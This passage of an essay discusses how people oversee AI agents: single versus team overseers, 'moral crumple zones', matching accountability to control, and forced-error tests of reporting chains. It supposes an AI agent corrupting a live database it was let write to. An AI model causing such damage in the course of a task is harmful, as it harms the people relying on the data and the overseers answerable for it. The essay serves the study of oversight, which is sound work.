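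A single person may also notice combinations that nobody thought to report. Passi and Singh spent time in a biology laboratory testing AI agents on fruit fly data. One task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible.

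The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, knew both how flies walk and how the software counts, and could explain how the labels would slip. A biologist who didn't program might have accepted the graph, and a programmer who didn't know flies might have accepted the code, with no obvious reason for either to consult the other. This is perhaps the best argument for a single overseer, because the messages that specialists agree to send each other only cover dangers that somebody has foreseen.

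It is also clearer who must answer for a failure when one person meets every condition. When several people could have stopped an AI agent, each can say they expected someone else to, and an investigator has to reconstruct who knew what. OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face break-in left much of this uncertain.

### When no such person exists

These advantages depend on finding someone who can do the whole job. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five AI agents had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words to answer this simple question. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would need half an hour just to read them. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes the general point that a person's involvement doesn't guarantee effective control over systems that work at a speed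 and scale far beyond what humans can manage.

An organisation can still appoint an overseer in name only. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for what that person may become. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator can take the blame for an accident and protect the reputation of a technical system they had little control over.

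Passi and Singh see this risk for people who use AI agents. When OpenAI introduced an agent for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control" and could interrupt the agent at any time. Passi and Singh reply that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. They argue that effective intervention depends on knowledge of the system, observation of its actions and real control over its behaviour. Companies, they say, tend to neglect the first two because a confirmation prompt is easier to build. Their fieldwork shows why users find it hard to intervene effectively, but it doesn't test whether a team would do better.

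In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, the legal scholar Jake Goldenfein is more suspicious of oversight requirements in general. The paper distinguishes laws that treat the overseer as a final decision-maker, as a system operator or as an input in a supply chain. Each approach gives an organisation a different way to distribute accountability and liability. An organisation may therefore choose an arrangement partly for legal convenience rather than for how well it catches errors.

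Dividing the job doesn't remove this danger. A hospital could blame a nurse for not objecting loudly enough, and a company could blame an engineer whose message nobody read. People with little authority may be even easier to blame when an organisation can point to a document describing their role.

### Matching accountability to control

Gudela Grote, Sharon Parker and Kevin Crowston, who study work and organisations, address this problem in *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 theoretical paper. They argue that control and accountability should be aligned for both the developers and the users of AI. Roughly, this means that people should have to answer for what they can control.

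Someone with accountability but no control is in a moral crumple zone, while someone with control but no accountability has less reason to be careful. For example, a developer might decide which actions an AI agent records but never hear from the people who depend on those records. Because developers' choices limit what users can see and do, an organisation can't align accountability with control just by changing the users' job descriptions.

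Alignment doesn't require a single overseer. The engineer can be responsible for reporting what the logs show, the liaison for keeping an accurate list of live databases, and the director for responding to the reports. Passi and Singh similarly recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, revoke its access, inspect its records and escalate a concern, and that they give these people the time and training to do it.

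But a list of individual duties can leave something out, and nobody is accountable for the list itself. If it doesn't require the engineer to report database writes, the agent can corrupt the database even though all three colleagues fulfill their duties.

### One person who answers for the connections

A possible compromise is to make one person answerable for whether the team combines its members' knowledge, without requiring that person to know everything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe something close to this in aviation. Airliners have automatic systems for avoiding collisions, which pilots can override. In earlier work, van den Hoven argued that pilots have a duty to check in advance whether their equipment will let them do what they ought to do, or to have others inspect it. A pilot who could have checked and didn't may be responsible for a later collision, even if nothing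 could have prevented it by then.

The pilot doesn't have to understand every component, and inevitably relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of these people fails through no fault of the pilot, responsibility moves to that person. Designers must build the system so that users can carry out the check without undue difficulty.

In the three-person example, the director could do the checking. Before the agent starts work, the director would ask what damage it could do, who would notice each sign of that damage, and how that person would report it. Asking a question such as "what would make a database write dangerous?" could reveal the connection between p and q. The director still wouldn't be able to read a log, but would be accountable for whether somebody reads the logs and knows what to report.

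This person can also test the arrangement. AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which a system produces some wrong outputs in a test environment to see whether people catch them. A team could do the same by having the agent write to a test database that everyone believes is live. In the earlier calculation, both necessary reports get through with probability 0.81. At that rate, the team would pass ten tests in a row with probability 0.81¹⁰ ≈ 0.12, so ten tests would have an 88% chance of revealing at least one lost report. The director wouldn't need technical knowledge to see the result.

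The compromise still requires one person to meet all four conditions, but for the risk that the team will fail to stop the agent, not the risk that the agent will corrupt the database. The director needs the power to change the reporting rules, enough knowledge to see where they fail, the self-control to keep testing them and the intention to make them work. Most people could learn to do this more easily than they could learn to understand both the agent and every database it might touch.

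This arrangement doesn't cover everything that Ryo could do alone. A director can test only the combinations that somebody has thought of, so the team also needs regular sessions where specialists show one another ordinary work and ask about anything odd. The arrangement is also too slow for a system that can cause serious harm within seconds, which needs an automatic stop or a fully qualified person at the controls.

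The job could also become another moral crumple zone. Suppose the department refuses to say which of its databases are live, and the director has no power to make it answer or to keep the agent switched off until it does. The director would then be accountable for a connection they couldn't make, and it would be unfair to blame them when the warning about q never arrived.
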